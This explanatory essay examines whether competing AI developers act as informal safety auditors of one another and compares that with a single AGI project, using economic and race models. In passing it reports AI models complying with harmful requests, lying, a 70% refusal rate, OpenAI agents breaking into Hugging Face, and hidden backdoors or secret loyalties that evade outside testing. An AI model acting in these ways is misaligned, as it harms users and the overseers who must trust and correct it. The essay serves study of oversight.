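# Rival AI Developers as Informal Auditors and Benchmarks for One Another's Safety

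## What it means for AI developers to check one another

On 27 August 2025 the competing AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models, although no law required the tests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of whether models invent facts. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went along with clearly harmful requests from simulated users more readily than the testers expected, at least when the set-up encouraged it.

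Developers of advanced AI check one another in several loose ways. They criticise each other's precautions in public, hire each other's disillusioned staff, and show by their own conduct which precautions a company can take and still stay in business. An informal audit is scrutiny of a developer by outsiders who have no contract or legal duty to examine it. A competitor can also serve as an external benchmark, meaning that people judge another developer against its conduct or results. These checks require at least two developers at a comparable level, and some proposals for the future of AI would leave only one.

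### Terms

A frontier developer is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, applies the term to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

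In a single project, one national or international body does all the leading work in its bloc or the whole world towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). A single Western project could still compare itself with Chinese developers, but a worldwide project would have no other developers to compare itself with.

Much of what competitors know about each other comes from published documents such as system cards, which developers release with a model to report its safety tests and results. For its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, for example, OpenAI tested everyday safety, such as the handling of disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings, because most people use the models that way. It tested dangerous capabilities at the highest setting to find their upper limit, and concluded that neither new model reached its "High"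 threshold for AI self-improvement.

That threshold is part of OpenAI's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025); the first dates from September 2023. The policies cover similar ground, so a reader can compare them. In December 2025, METR counted eight that set conditions for halting development of a model. The other four, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, did not.

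Anyone with an account, including a competitor, can also test a developer's models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. The tester sees the model's answers but usually learns little about how the developer trained it or what the developer's staff have said about it in private. Bowman and colleagues had to leave out every test that depends on reading a model's private reasoning text. API results are also an imperfect guide to how a product like ChatGPT behaves, because the developer may add instructions and safety filters to the product.

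### Four things a competitor can do

The simplest way for AI developers to check one another is to expose failures. A competitor's researchers can tell the criticised company privately, so that its engineers can repair the fault before anyone exploits it. They can also publish the finding, so that customers, journalists and regulators hear of it too. Private disclosure works only if the company wants to fix the fault. Publication adds embarrassment, lost sales and sometimes legal exposure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's Attorney General can sue over violations of SB 53 and seek up to $1 million for each, so a competitor's finding might give state lawyers a starting point for a case.

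Competitors are unusual in having both the skill and the motive to check a developer's safety. Newspapers seldom have the skill, and university groups may have little to gain. Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that merging projects would leave fewer actors with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Its particular concern is secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a hidden master, because outsiders would need great technical skill to detect them.

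A competitor's obvious weakness as an auditor is that it can expose only what it can see. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that he did not know whether Anthropic was developing AI safely, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*).

Competitors can also publish contrasting safety results, which are useful even when no one has failed. A refusal rate of 70% is hard to interpret alone, because it could reflect proper caution or too much caution for the model to be useful. Another company's results on the same test help readers tell which. In a cross-evaluation, one developer runs its own safety tests on another's model, but two system cards that report the same test can serve a similar purpose.

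Customers who see such comparisons can change a developer's conduct by taking their business elsewhere. Forethought argues that competition rewards safer systems only to the extent that buyers want them and can tell the difference. The comparisons can also help the criticised company's own engineers, even if no customer notices them. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing test scenarios involves too many choices for any single research team to explore them all. A competitor's tests may therefore reveal a type of failure that the developer's own staff never thought to look for. They will not help with shared blind spots, which are types of failure that several reviewers all miss because they use similar methods or assumptions. Companies that build similar models in similar ways may well share some.

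The least information gets out when a developer hires people who left a competitor in protest. The new employer learns something about what went wrong, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, but the public may learn only that somebody left. Even before anyone leaves, though, managers have a reason to listen to a worried researcher if they know she could do the same job at a competitor. If she left, the company would lose her skill and the competitor would gain it.

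Some go further and found a competitor themselves. In November 2026 a podcaster asked Altman about four people who had left OpenAI and gone their own ways, among them Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026) reports that Altman said many people come to trust only themselves to build this technology because so much is at stake. In his account, they think the other side's approach is bad and so cannot let it accumulate power. Altman is not a neutral source on why people left his company, but if he is right, such departures both discipline the old employer and add another competitor to the race.

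Lastly, a competitor can show that a safer method works. Other developers can then no longer credibly claim that the precaution is impossible or would ruin them, critics can hold them to the same standard, and regulators can consider requiring every company to do what one already does. When competition raises safety standards in this way, people call it a race to the top, as opposed to a race to the bottom, in which competition leads developers to lower their standards.

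Promises can have some of the same effect as demonstrations. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI named its first four groups of assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Critics immediately compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

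Outsiders could measure OpenAI against a competitor's pledge, and OpenAI went part of the way towards matching it. It is harder to tell how much of that change was due to Anthropic. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a September agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

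### Who else can check

Four kinds of organization can check an AI developer's safety: the developer itself, its competitors, governments, and independent evaluators, which are bodies outside the developers that test models or inspect safety practices. Government testing institutes belong to both of the last two groups, since they test as evaluators do but answer to a state. The four kinds differ in who pays them, how much they can see, and what they stand to gain from bad news about the developer.

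| Checker | Who pays | Access | What it gains from finding a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer itself | The developer | Potentially everything: unreleased models, training data, private reasoning text, staff | A chance to repair the fault early, at the price of delay and perhaps bad publicity |
| A competitor | The competitor | Released models through an API, published documents, whatever former staff may lawfully tell | Customers, recruits and standing; better tests for its own models |
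| An independent evaluator | Donors, developers' fees, or a mix | Anything from an API to months on site, on terms the developer agrees to | A reputation for rigour, with some risk that the developer will not invite it back |
| A government | Taxpayers | Voluntary testing before release; documents that the law makes compulsory; evidence obtained through the courts | Protection of the public and political credit; grounds for penalties |

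In much of this table, people with more access have less motive to report problems. The developer's own staff see the most and have the most to lose. One remedy is to have other people read their work, as Anthropic did in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by two of its own researchers and another by METR.

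A competitor has nearly the reverse problem. It has every reason to find fault, but it can see little of a rival's work and ordinarily has no access to a model until its release. Some problems can't be caught that late. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an independent evaluator with an interest in deeper access, but its point about timing holds regardless, and it applies even more strongly to competitors.

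Independent evaluators usually get access to a model earlier than competitors do. OpenAI stated in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave early and near-final versions of its 2025 model o3 to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. Under the November 2026 programme, six people from Apollo Research are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are called embedded evaluators, meaning independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, though OpenAI's terms give them less than that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI decides much of what they see and chooses which of its staff they may speak with. A company can't set such terms for a competitor that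 tests its public models and publishes the results, as long as the competitor can still get an account.

Governments, unlike the others, can compel developers to act. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

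### The question

If one project replaced today's several frontier developers, which of the four functions would disappear, which could someone rebuild by other means, and what would that take?

A project without rivals could still have other checks. Evaluators and government inspectors could look for failures. The project could set its own teams to compete with each other, or let outside companies adapt its models and sell the results. It could also keep a confidential channel for worried staff, as SB 53 already requires of employers, although staff would still have no rival developer to move to. Forethought objects that all such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. A company that ignores its competitors may lose customers, but a monopoly could dismiss its reviewers without that risk, unless someone more powerful intervened. SB 53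 might also not cover all of a federal project's work, since Goodwin notes that its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity.

Keeping the competitors separate also has a drawback, because the rivalry that gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to examine each other also gives them a reason to hurry. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without their rivalry. A fair assessment of a merger therefore has to weigh the checks it would destroy against the haste it might remove.

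People disagree about whether the checks AI developers provide on one another justify the competition between them. Some think nothing else can replace rivalry as a check, and Altman, who runs one of the rivals, says the world is much better off with several competing AI efforts. Others think a single accountable project would be safer because it would have no domestic competitors to race and could supply its own reviewers. A third group, including Apollo Research, would rely mainly on independent evaluators with the same access as employees, regardless of how many developers there are.

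## The view that rivals provide a check a single project would lose

Davidson and Hadshar make the fullest case for keeping several AI developers in a note on a single Western project, which they wrote for Forethought in December 2024 and updated the following March. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text and other data. By that definition, development would not be centralised if a government licensed every large training run but several companies carried them out. The note also covers international racing and the theft of models, but its argument about checks is mostly in its discussion of power.

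### How the argument runs

A merged project would have the combined staff, chips and money of its member companies. Davidson and Hadshar worry that it would also escape some of the constraints on those companies, including scrutiny by rival experts. The people best placed to spot a false safety claim have often trained a comparable model, and after a merger many of them would work for the project making the claim.

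A single project would also have no competitor to outdo on safety. On this view, competition pushes companies to build safer products and to publish safety research, which makes them look more responsible than their competitors. Companies can also compete on guarantees that their systems serve the public and do not favour the people who built them. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers can ask each for evidence of that. If there is only one supplier, the bank can still ask, but it can't switch to another if the evidence is poor.

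Such guarantees matter because a model could have secret loyalties. A secret loyalty might be a slight, constant bias, so that the model gives good advice that leans towards the interests of its developers or some small group. It might also be a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when someone supplies the right trigger. Either could help someone seize power, and Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install one more easily than competing projects could.

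A project without competitors could also keep its best models to itself. A company that holds back its strongest model risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so competition tends to put strong models where outsiders can test them. A commenter on the note objected that a monopolist would also want to sell its models, at monopoly prices. Another replied that it could sell weaker models at those prices and keep the strongest for its own use. In that case, a merger would remove both the competitors and much of what journalists or university groups could have examined.

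Davidson and Hadshar accept that a single project could have safeguards. Lawmakers could make it disclose more about its capabilities and risk analyses, and could bar it from political lobbying or from investing in media companies. A stricter version, raised in the discussion, would confine the project to pre-training and related safety work, and leave more than five private companies to turn the models into products. Those companies could find flaws much as competitors do now, though they would depend on the project for the models they were criticising.

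Davidson and Hadshar object that all of these arrangements would still depend on policy. A ban on lobbying lasts only as long as someone can enforce it, and the project under the ban would keep growing more powerful. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it had grown powerful enough to do so, and they have seen no plan that comes close to answering the question. Anthropic, by contrast, can criticise OpenAI without any government's backing, and OpenAI has no power to close Anthropic down.

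### How sure its authors are

Forethought labels the note as rough, and its authors say it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because of the power it would concentrate. They list seven ways in which that guess could be wrong, and three of them bear directly on the value of rivals as a check:

- Someone might design robust controls for a single project, although the authors have seen nothing very convincing so far.
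- Regulation might fail to restrain the race between companies, in which case keeping the rivals would cost more than they assume.
- The danger of AI escaping human control might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. The authors put the chance of doom from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimate. Someone with a much higher estimate has more reason to trade away rivals for caution, if a merger would in fact bring caution.

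They also think that the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

The claim about customers drew the most criticism in the discussion. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, one critic wrote that several companies had put out models that blatantly lied, and that many consumers, including the critic, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. A defender of having multiple projects agreed that this counted somewhat against relying on consumer pressure. Secret loyalties make the problem worse, because a disloyal model could behave well in everyday use and give customers no reason to complain. Customers would need an expert to warn them, so the incentive to compete on safety depends a good deal on the outside scrutiny it is supposed to supplement.

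The same defender still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. This is sensible, because a second developer ends the monopoly on expertise, while a sixth adds little scrutiny and may add to the haste that a single project might avoid.

Critics also pointed out that every extra developer adds a source of danger. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of building a catastrophically misaligned system, three developers have about a 14% chance between them (1 − 0.95³). Davidson replied that a single responsible developer might make the others safer by publishing strong evidence that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, sharing a method that prevents it, or proving that careful development can be profitable. One critic doubted that companies would share such valuable methods with competitors. Davidson expected the benefit to outweigh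 the added danger by a large margin for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending the world.

### Why opposed interests can bring out the truth

The belief that rivals will expose one another is much older than AI, and economists have studied when it is true. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined decision-makers who get their information from people with a stake in the decision. These people can withhold information but cannot invent it, because what they report is verifiable.

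One interested party may be enough to get safety information disclosed if its audience is shrewd. Suppose a developer has a safety score between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and can either publish it or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent developer has an average score of 5, every developer above 5 will publish. Buyers then realise that silent developers score between 0 and 5 and average 2.5, so every developer above 2.5 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has any reason to stay silent. The same reasoning applies when there is only one developer, so Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the party wants.

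This weakens the claim that nothing can replace rivals, because a single project facing such a regulator could hide little that the regulator knew to ask about. The case for rivals therefore rests on regulators and customers who fall short of that standard, perhaps because they don't know that a particular test exists or that the project has run it. According to Milgrom and Roberts, competition alone generally doesn't solve this problem, but it can if the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough. A competitor that knows about the test has a reason to bring it up.

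Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News*, give the condition for competition to bring out the truth. Whatever the truth is, at least one party must want people to believe it, and the audience must hear from all of them. For example, if only OpenAI's model has a certain flaw, Anthropic wants people to know, and vice versa. If neither model has it, both companies are happy to say so. With two developers, the condition fails only when both models have the flaw, because then neither company gains much from raising the subject. With a single project, it fails whenever that project's model has the flaw.

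Newspapers checked one another in this way during Crédit Mobilier, an American bribery scandal of the 1870s. Most of the congressmen accused of taking bribes were Republicans. Gentzkow and Shapiro report that Democratic and independent papers gave the scandal much more space and printed more of the key facts, while one Republican paper called the whole story false. People who read papers from both sides, as many did then, could piece together what had happened. Those who read only a Republican paper were much less likely to learn the important facts. A customer who reads only one developer's system card is in a similar position, because it gives only that developer's account.

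Opposed interests also affect how hard people look for the facts. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) models an organization that must choose between two causes or leave things as they are, and that can reward investigators only according to its final decision. An investigator who has found good evidence for one cause doesn't want to find equally good evidence for the other, because the two would cancel out and the investigator would lose the reward. Giving each cause its own advocate removes this conflict, much as a court hears separate lawyers for the two sides. An AI company's safety staff resemble the single investigator, since their employer wants both an honest test and a product to sell, while a competitor's researchers have only one side to argue. But the model doesn't require the advocates to work for different companies, so a single project could in principle appoint its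 own.

A model of the newspaper trade also shows how outsiders might suppress a finding that several companies share. Gentzkow and Shapiro simplify earlier work by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat, in which a government tries to pay newspapers to bury an embarrassing story. Suppose a paper that printed the story alone would earn 10, and the government would pay up to 25 to keep it quiet. A single paper accepts a bribe of 10. Two papers need 10 each, since either could print the story alone if the other stayed silent, and the government can afford the total of 20. Three papers would cost it 30, so the story comes out. In general, the government can buy silence only if the most it would pay, divided by the number of papers, is at least what an exclusive would earn.

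Something similar happened with the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration got a court order that stopped the *New York Times* from printing them. Three television networks then turned the documents down, but the *Washington Post* published them. For AI, the model supports Davidson and Hadshar's fear that a single project would grow too close to the US government, since an administration that wanted to hide a flaw would have only one organization to persuade. Gentzkow and Shapiro caution, though, that a government using threats instead of payments might silence any number of companies, because a severe enough threat never has to be carried out.

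### How much each extra checker adds

The value of several checkers depends heavily on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that three outsiders examine a model and each has a 0.3 chance of catching a given flaw. If their chances are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so at least one catches it with probability of about 0.66.

Now suppose that half of all flaws are invisible to everyone, and that each outsider catches each remaining flaw with probability 0.6. Each outsider still catches 0.3 of all flaws, so nobody could tell the difference from one outsider's record. But all three miss a visible flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they catch 0.936 of the visible half, which is only 0.47 of the total.

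| Number of outsiders | Chance that at least one catches the flaw, if they are independent | The same chance, if half of all flaws are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, adding competitors can never raise the figure above one half. A fourth outsider with the same blind spot would add about 0.02. A fourth who also caught 0.3 of all flaws, but by a quite different method that worked equally well on the half the others can't detect, would add 0.16, about eight times as much.

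A company in a field of four has three competitors to examine it. If their scrutiny were the only outside check, merging all four companies would cut the chance of detection from 0.66 to zero in the independent case and from 0.47 to zero in the other. One good outside reviewer would make up nearly two thirds of the smaller loss.

Gentzkow and Shapiro make the same point about news. Extra newspapers add little if they all reprint the same wire stories, and a monopolist could in principle consult many different sources by itself. The number of companies therefore proves little, and economists who favour competition have to show that competition changes what companies want to find and publish, as the models of opposed interests do.

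### Using one developer to measure another

Competitors can also be informative without criticising anyone. The regulator of a monopoly, such as a local water company, often has to base the permitted price on the company's own costs, which gives the company little reason to cut them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed tying each company's price to the costs of other, identical companies. Each company then keeps whatever it saves and can't pass on increases in its own costs. In the model, every company cuts costs by as much as is best for society. Shleifer pointed to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which used a very similar scheme to pay hospitals by type of diagnosis.

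Suppose three AI developers must tell a regulator how long a safety test takes, and they answer 4, 5 and 12 weeks. The regulator can hold the third developer to the average of the other two, 4.5 weeks, and ask it to explain the extra 7.5. The third developer can't raise its benchmark by exaggerating, because the benchmark depends only on the other two answers. If it were the only developer and claimed 12 weeks, the regulator would have no other figure to compare with the claim. The regulator could still watch the test or hire someone to repeat it, but would have no sign beforehand that 12 weeks was unusual.

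There may be a good explanation for the extra weeks. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences between companies if the regulator can observe them. If the third developer's model also handles video, and everyone agrees that testing video takes 2 weeks, its benchmark rises to 6.5 weeks, leaving 5.5 unexplained. A harder problem is that the regulator cares about more than speed. The developer that takes 12 weeks might be the only one doing the test properly, and a strict benchmark would then push it to copy the two that rush. A yardstick for safety therefore also needs a measure of quality, such as how many planted flaws each test finds. Even without one, the regulator can see from the three answers that at least one developer should explain its time.

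The developers could also coordinate their answers. If all three said 12 weeks, each would face a benchmark of 12 weeks. Chong and Huet (2006) studied this danger in a model of two identical companies that repeatedly face such a regulator, and found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the company that tells the truth. Rewarding the developer that admits the test takes 4 weeks might work the same way. Although a lone developer could not collude, it would also have no rival to reveal that its answer was false.

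### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

These models require verifiable facts, parties with conflicting interests, and access to the relevant information. The yardstick model also requires developers similar enough to compare. AI developers meet these conditions to very different degrees.

A competitor's claims about how a released model behaves are fairly easy to verify, because other people can repeat its tests, at least until the developer changes the model. Claims about training methods, internal security or privately discussed risks are much harder to check. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can safely rely on two equally informed advisers with conflicting interests when the consequences of misreporting are bad enough to prevent it. Fines alone are probably too small to do this in AI. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million a violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue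 for any developer large enough to face the law's heavier duties. Fear of being caught by a competitor may well deter companies more.

Competing AI companies have opposing interests over whose model is safer, because they want the same customers and researchers. Their interests conflict much less over whether frontier AI as a whole is too dangerous, since none of them gains if the public distrusts all frontier models. Customers' preferences can also reduce the conflict. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, found that when readers share a belief they like to see confirmed, competing newspapers all slant their stories towards it, and competition lowers the price without making the news more accurate. If nearly all customers prefer a capable and agreeable model to a cautious one, AI companies have a similar reason to put capability and agreeableness ahead of caution.

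Conflicting interests don't guarantee that rivals will make the effort to check one another either. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is burdensome, an informant may reveal less because others are revealing more, and an extra informant can leave the decision-maker worse off. Careful tests of a competitor's model take skilled staff away from other work, so each developer might leave the job to the others. When the burden falls on hiding or falsifying information instead, the effect reverses and one informant's openness encourages the next. A law that punished concealment and paid for testing would push AI companies towards this second case.

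Access is the condition that AI developers meet least well, since competitors can ordinarily examine only released models. The problem is especially serious for secret loyalties, the danger for which Davidson and Hadshar rely most on rival experts. A competitor could send a model a million questions and still miss a backdoor that needs one particular phrase. It has a better chance of detecting a subtler loyalty, such as a model's tendency to recommend policies that favour its owners. If two competitors' models don't share that tendency, anyone who puts the same questions to all three can notice the difference without seeing inside any of them. With a single project, there would be no rival models to compare.

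The models also assume that the audience hears every side and can judge the arguments. One critic of Davidson and Hadshar guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one family of AI systems was safe and another was not. Another participant replied that a few experts are often enough, because everyone else can defer to a government testing institute or a regulator. Such a body could also choose the order in which it hears the companies. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) finds that public advocacy, in which a decision-maker openly consults parties with opposed interests one after another, is the only minimal arrangement that is both efficient and robust to collusion. A regulator could apply this to AI by having a competitor publish its criticism of a model, then requiring the developer to answer in public.

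## The view that one accountable project is safer and can supply its own reviewers

Supporters of a single project argue that competition makes developers careless, so ending it would remove more danger than the rivals' scrutiny prevents. They also argue that such a project could employ its own sceptics and submit to outside inspection. The nearest precedent for rivalry within one project is the American nuclear weapons programme, in which the government has funded two competing design laboratories since 1952.

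### The main proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He mainly predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, once officials see it as a weapon. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps into a joint venture that works for the military as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does now.

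Aschenbrenner also thinks this would be safer than leaving AGI to companies. In his view, no company can stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and no chief executive should have sole command of something so powerful. A single project could also be more cautious. He imagines leaders with ambiguous safety measurements who must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Competing companies would have to persuade each other to wait, while a single project with a lead over China could use some of that lead to solve the safety problem.

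For oversight, Aschenbrenner relies on the institutions that already restrain the American military: courts, laws, Congress, and generals who refuse illegal orders. He points out that the United States does not keep its nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies own arsenals. Allied countries that joined the project would provide further checks. But few judges or senators could tell whether a safety test was any good. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate, and he isn't confident that the government would be competent.

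Also in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this as one of a growing number of calls for the government to help protect AI research from espionage and sabotage, and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. The original Manhattan Project is a poor model for oversight because, as Aschenbrenner notes, neither Congress nor even the vice president knew about it. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of any AGI project.

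Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a worldwide monopoly. One international facility would develop advanced AI, and member states would ban everyone else from training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. They argue that a model could become dangerous during training, so checking it afterwards may be too late, and overseers need to watch constantly and be able to abort a run. The facility would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe.

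Member governments would oversee the facility, which *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, describes as democratic oversight. Outside experts would see very little of the work. Staff would do compartmentalized work and sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of imprisonment, and the facility would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. These rules help keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but they also exclude many people who might spot a mistake. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest, as an alternative, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, with some loss of security and control.

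Forethought, which also published Davidson and Hadshar's case against centralising, offers the most detailed plan for oversight in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. Its main attraction is a temporary monopoly, which would let the project pause for a few months at a time without being overtaken. The author favours the idea only tentatively and worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Under the plan described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would make the everyday decisions, and other countries would have real influence over only a few important ones.

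Voting power would be proportional to ownership. The United States would own 52%, and eight other founding countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would together own 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that obey its rules and sell the remaining 23% to other members and investors. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which principles to train into it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five other founders.

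The requirement for founders to agree matters because the United States might otherwise be able to make even major decisions alone. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote with them. If they bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes, slightly more than two-thirds. The draft treaty that accompanies the plan omits the requirement.

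The plan also has physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would sit outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt each model and divide it among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree to unlock it. These safeguards would make it hard for one country to seize the project. They would do less to catch an honest mistake, because the leaders would still need someone to tell them when to use the kill switches.

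### How a race makes caution expensive

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model the argument against competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest-scoring team builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI succeeds with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster with probability 0.2.

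A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and when e is 1, each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is large, a team gains little from skimping on safety, because skill usually decides the race.

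How much safety the teams choose depends on what they know. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets safety at µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, this gives 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both take full precautions.

Cutting corners would gain a team nothing. If one team lowered its safety from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise by about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins would now carry a 0.1 chance of disaster. That expected loss of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 offsets the gain.

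If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), which here is x/2. Weaker teams choose less safety because they are less likely to win on capability alone. If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, their safety levels are 0.75 and 0.6, and so are their scores. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team sets its safety at the gap in capability divided by e, which is 0.3. Its score is then 1.2, exactly what the weaker team would score by abandoning all precautions, so the weaker team can't overtake it. The chance of disaster is 70%. The stronger team wins in all three cases, but it has to give up more safety when both teams know how close they are.

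For randomly chosen pairs of teams, the average chance of disaster is 0 when neither team knows any capabilities, 1/3 when each knows only its own, and 5/12 when each knows both. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following results for larger numbers of teams, again with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
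|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. However, having fewer teams can raise the risk when skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 10 and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is more likely to be strong enough not to need to cut corners.

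In this model, a lone team would take full precautions because it would win whatever it did. But this result follows from the model's assumptions. Any team that chooses complete safety achieves it, so there are no honest mistakes for an auditor to find. The model also assumes that a lone team has no other reason to hurry, such as a political deadline.

A merger of Western companies would still leave a race with China. Suppose four American developers and one Chinese developer are racing, with e = 0.5 and µ = 2, and everyone knows everyone's capability. The chance of disaster is 0.45. If the four American companies merge and nothing else changes, it falls to 0.23. If the merger also turns a commercial contest into a contest between states and raises e to 1, it falls only to 0.42. These figures leave out the extra strength of the merged project, which might give it enough of a lead that it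 could slow down.

### What the race implies for mutual auditing

The model's finding that knowledge raises the danger concerns knowledge about capability, so it is only a limited objection to rivals examining each other. Testing whether an AI system can improve itself, as OpenAI does in results published in its system cards, reveals a good deal about how far ahead the developer is, while testing whether a system invents facts reveals little. The finding therefore gives some reason for caution about publishing dangerous-capability scores, but little reason to keep refusal tests secret.

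The effect of knowledge also depends on enmity. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 0.1, the chance of disaster is about 10% when each team knows only its own capability and 5% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Teams that would be nearly as happy to see the other succeed as to succeed themselves are safer when they share what they know, though still not as safe as if they knew nothing. This suggests that reviewers within one project could exchange information about capability with less danger than competing companies could.

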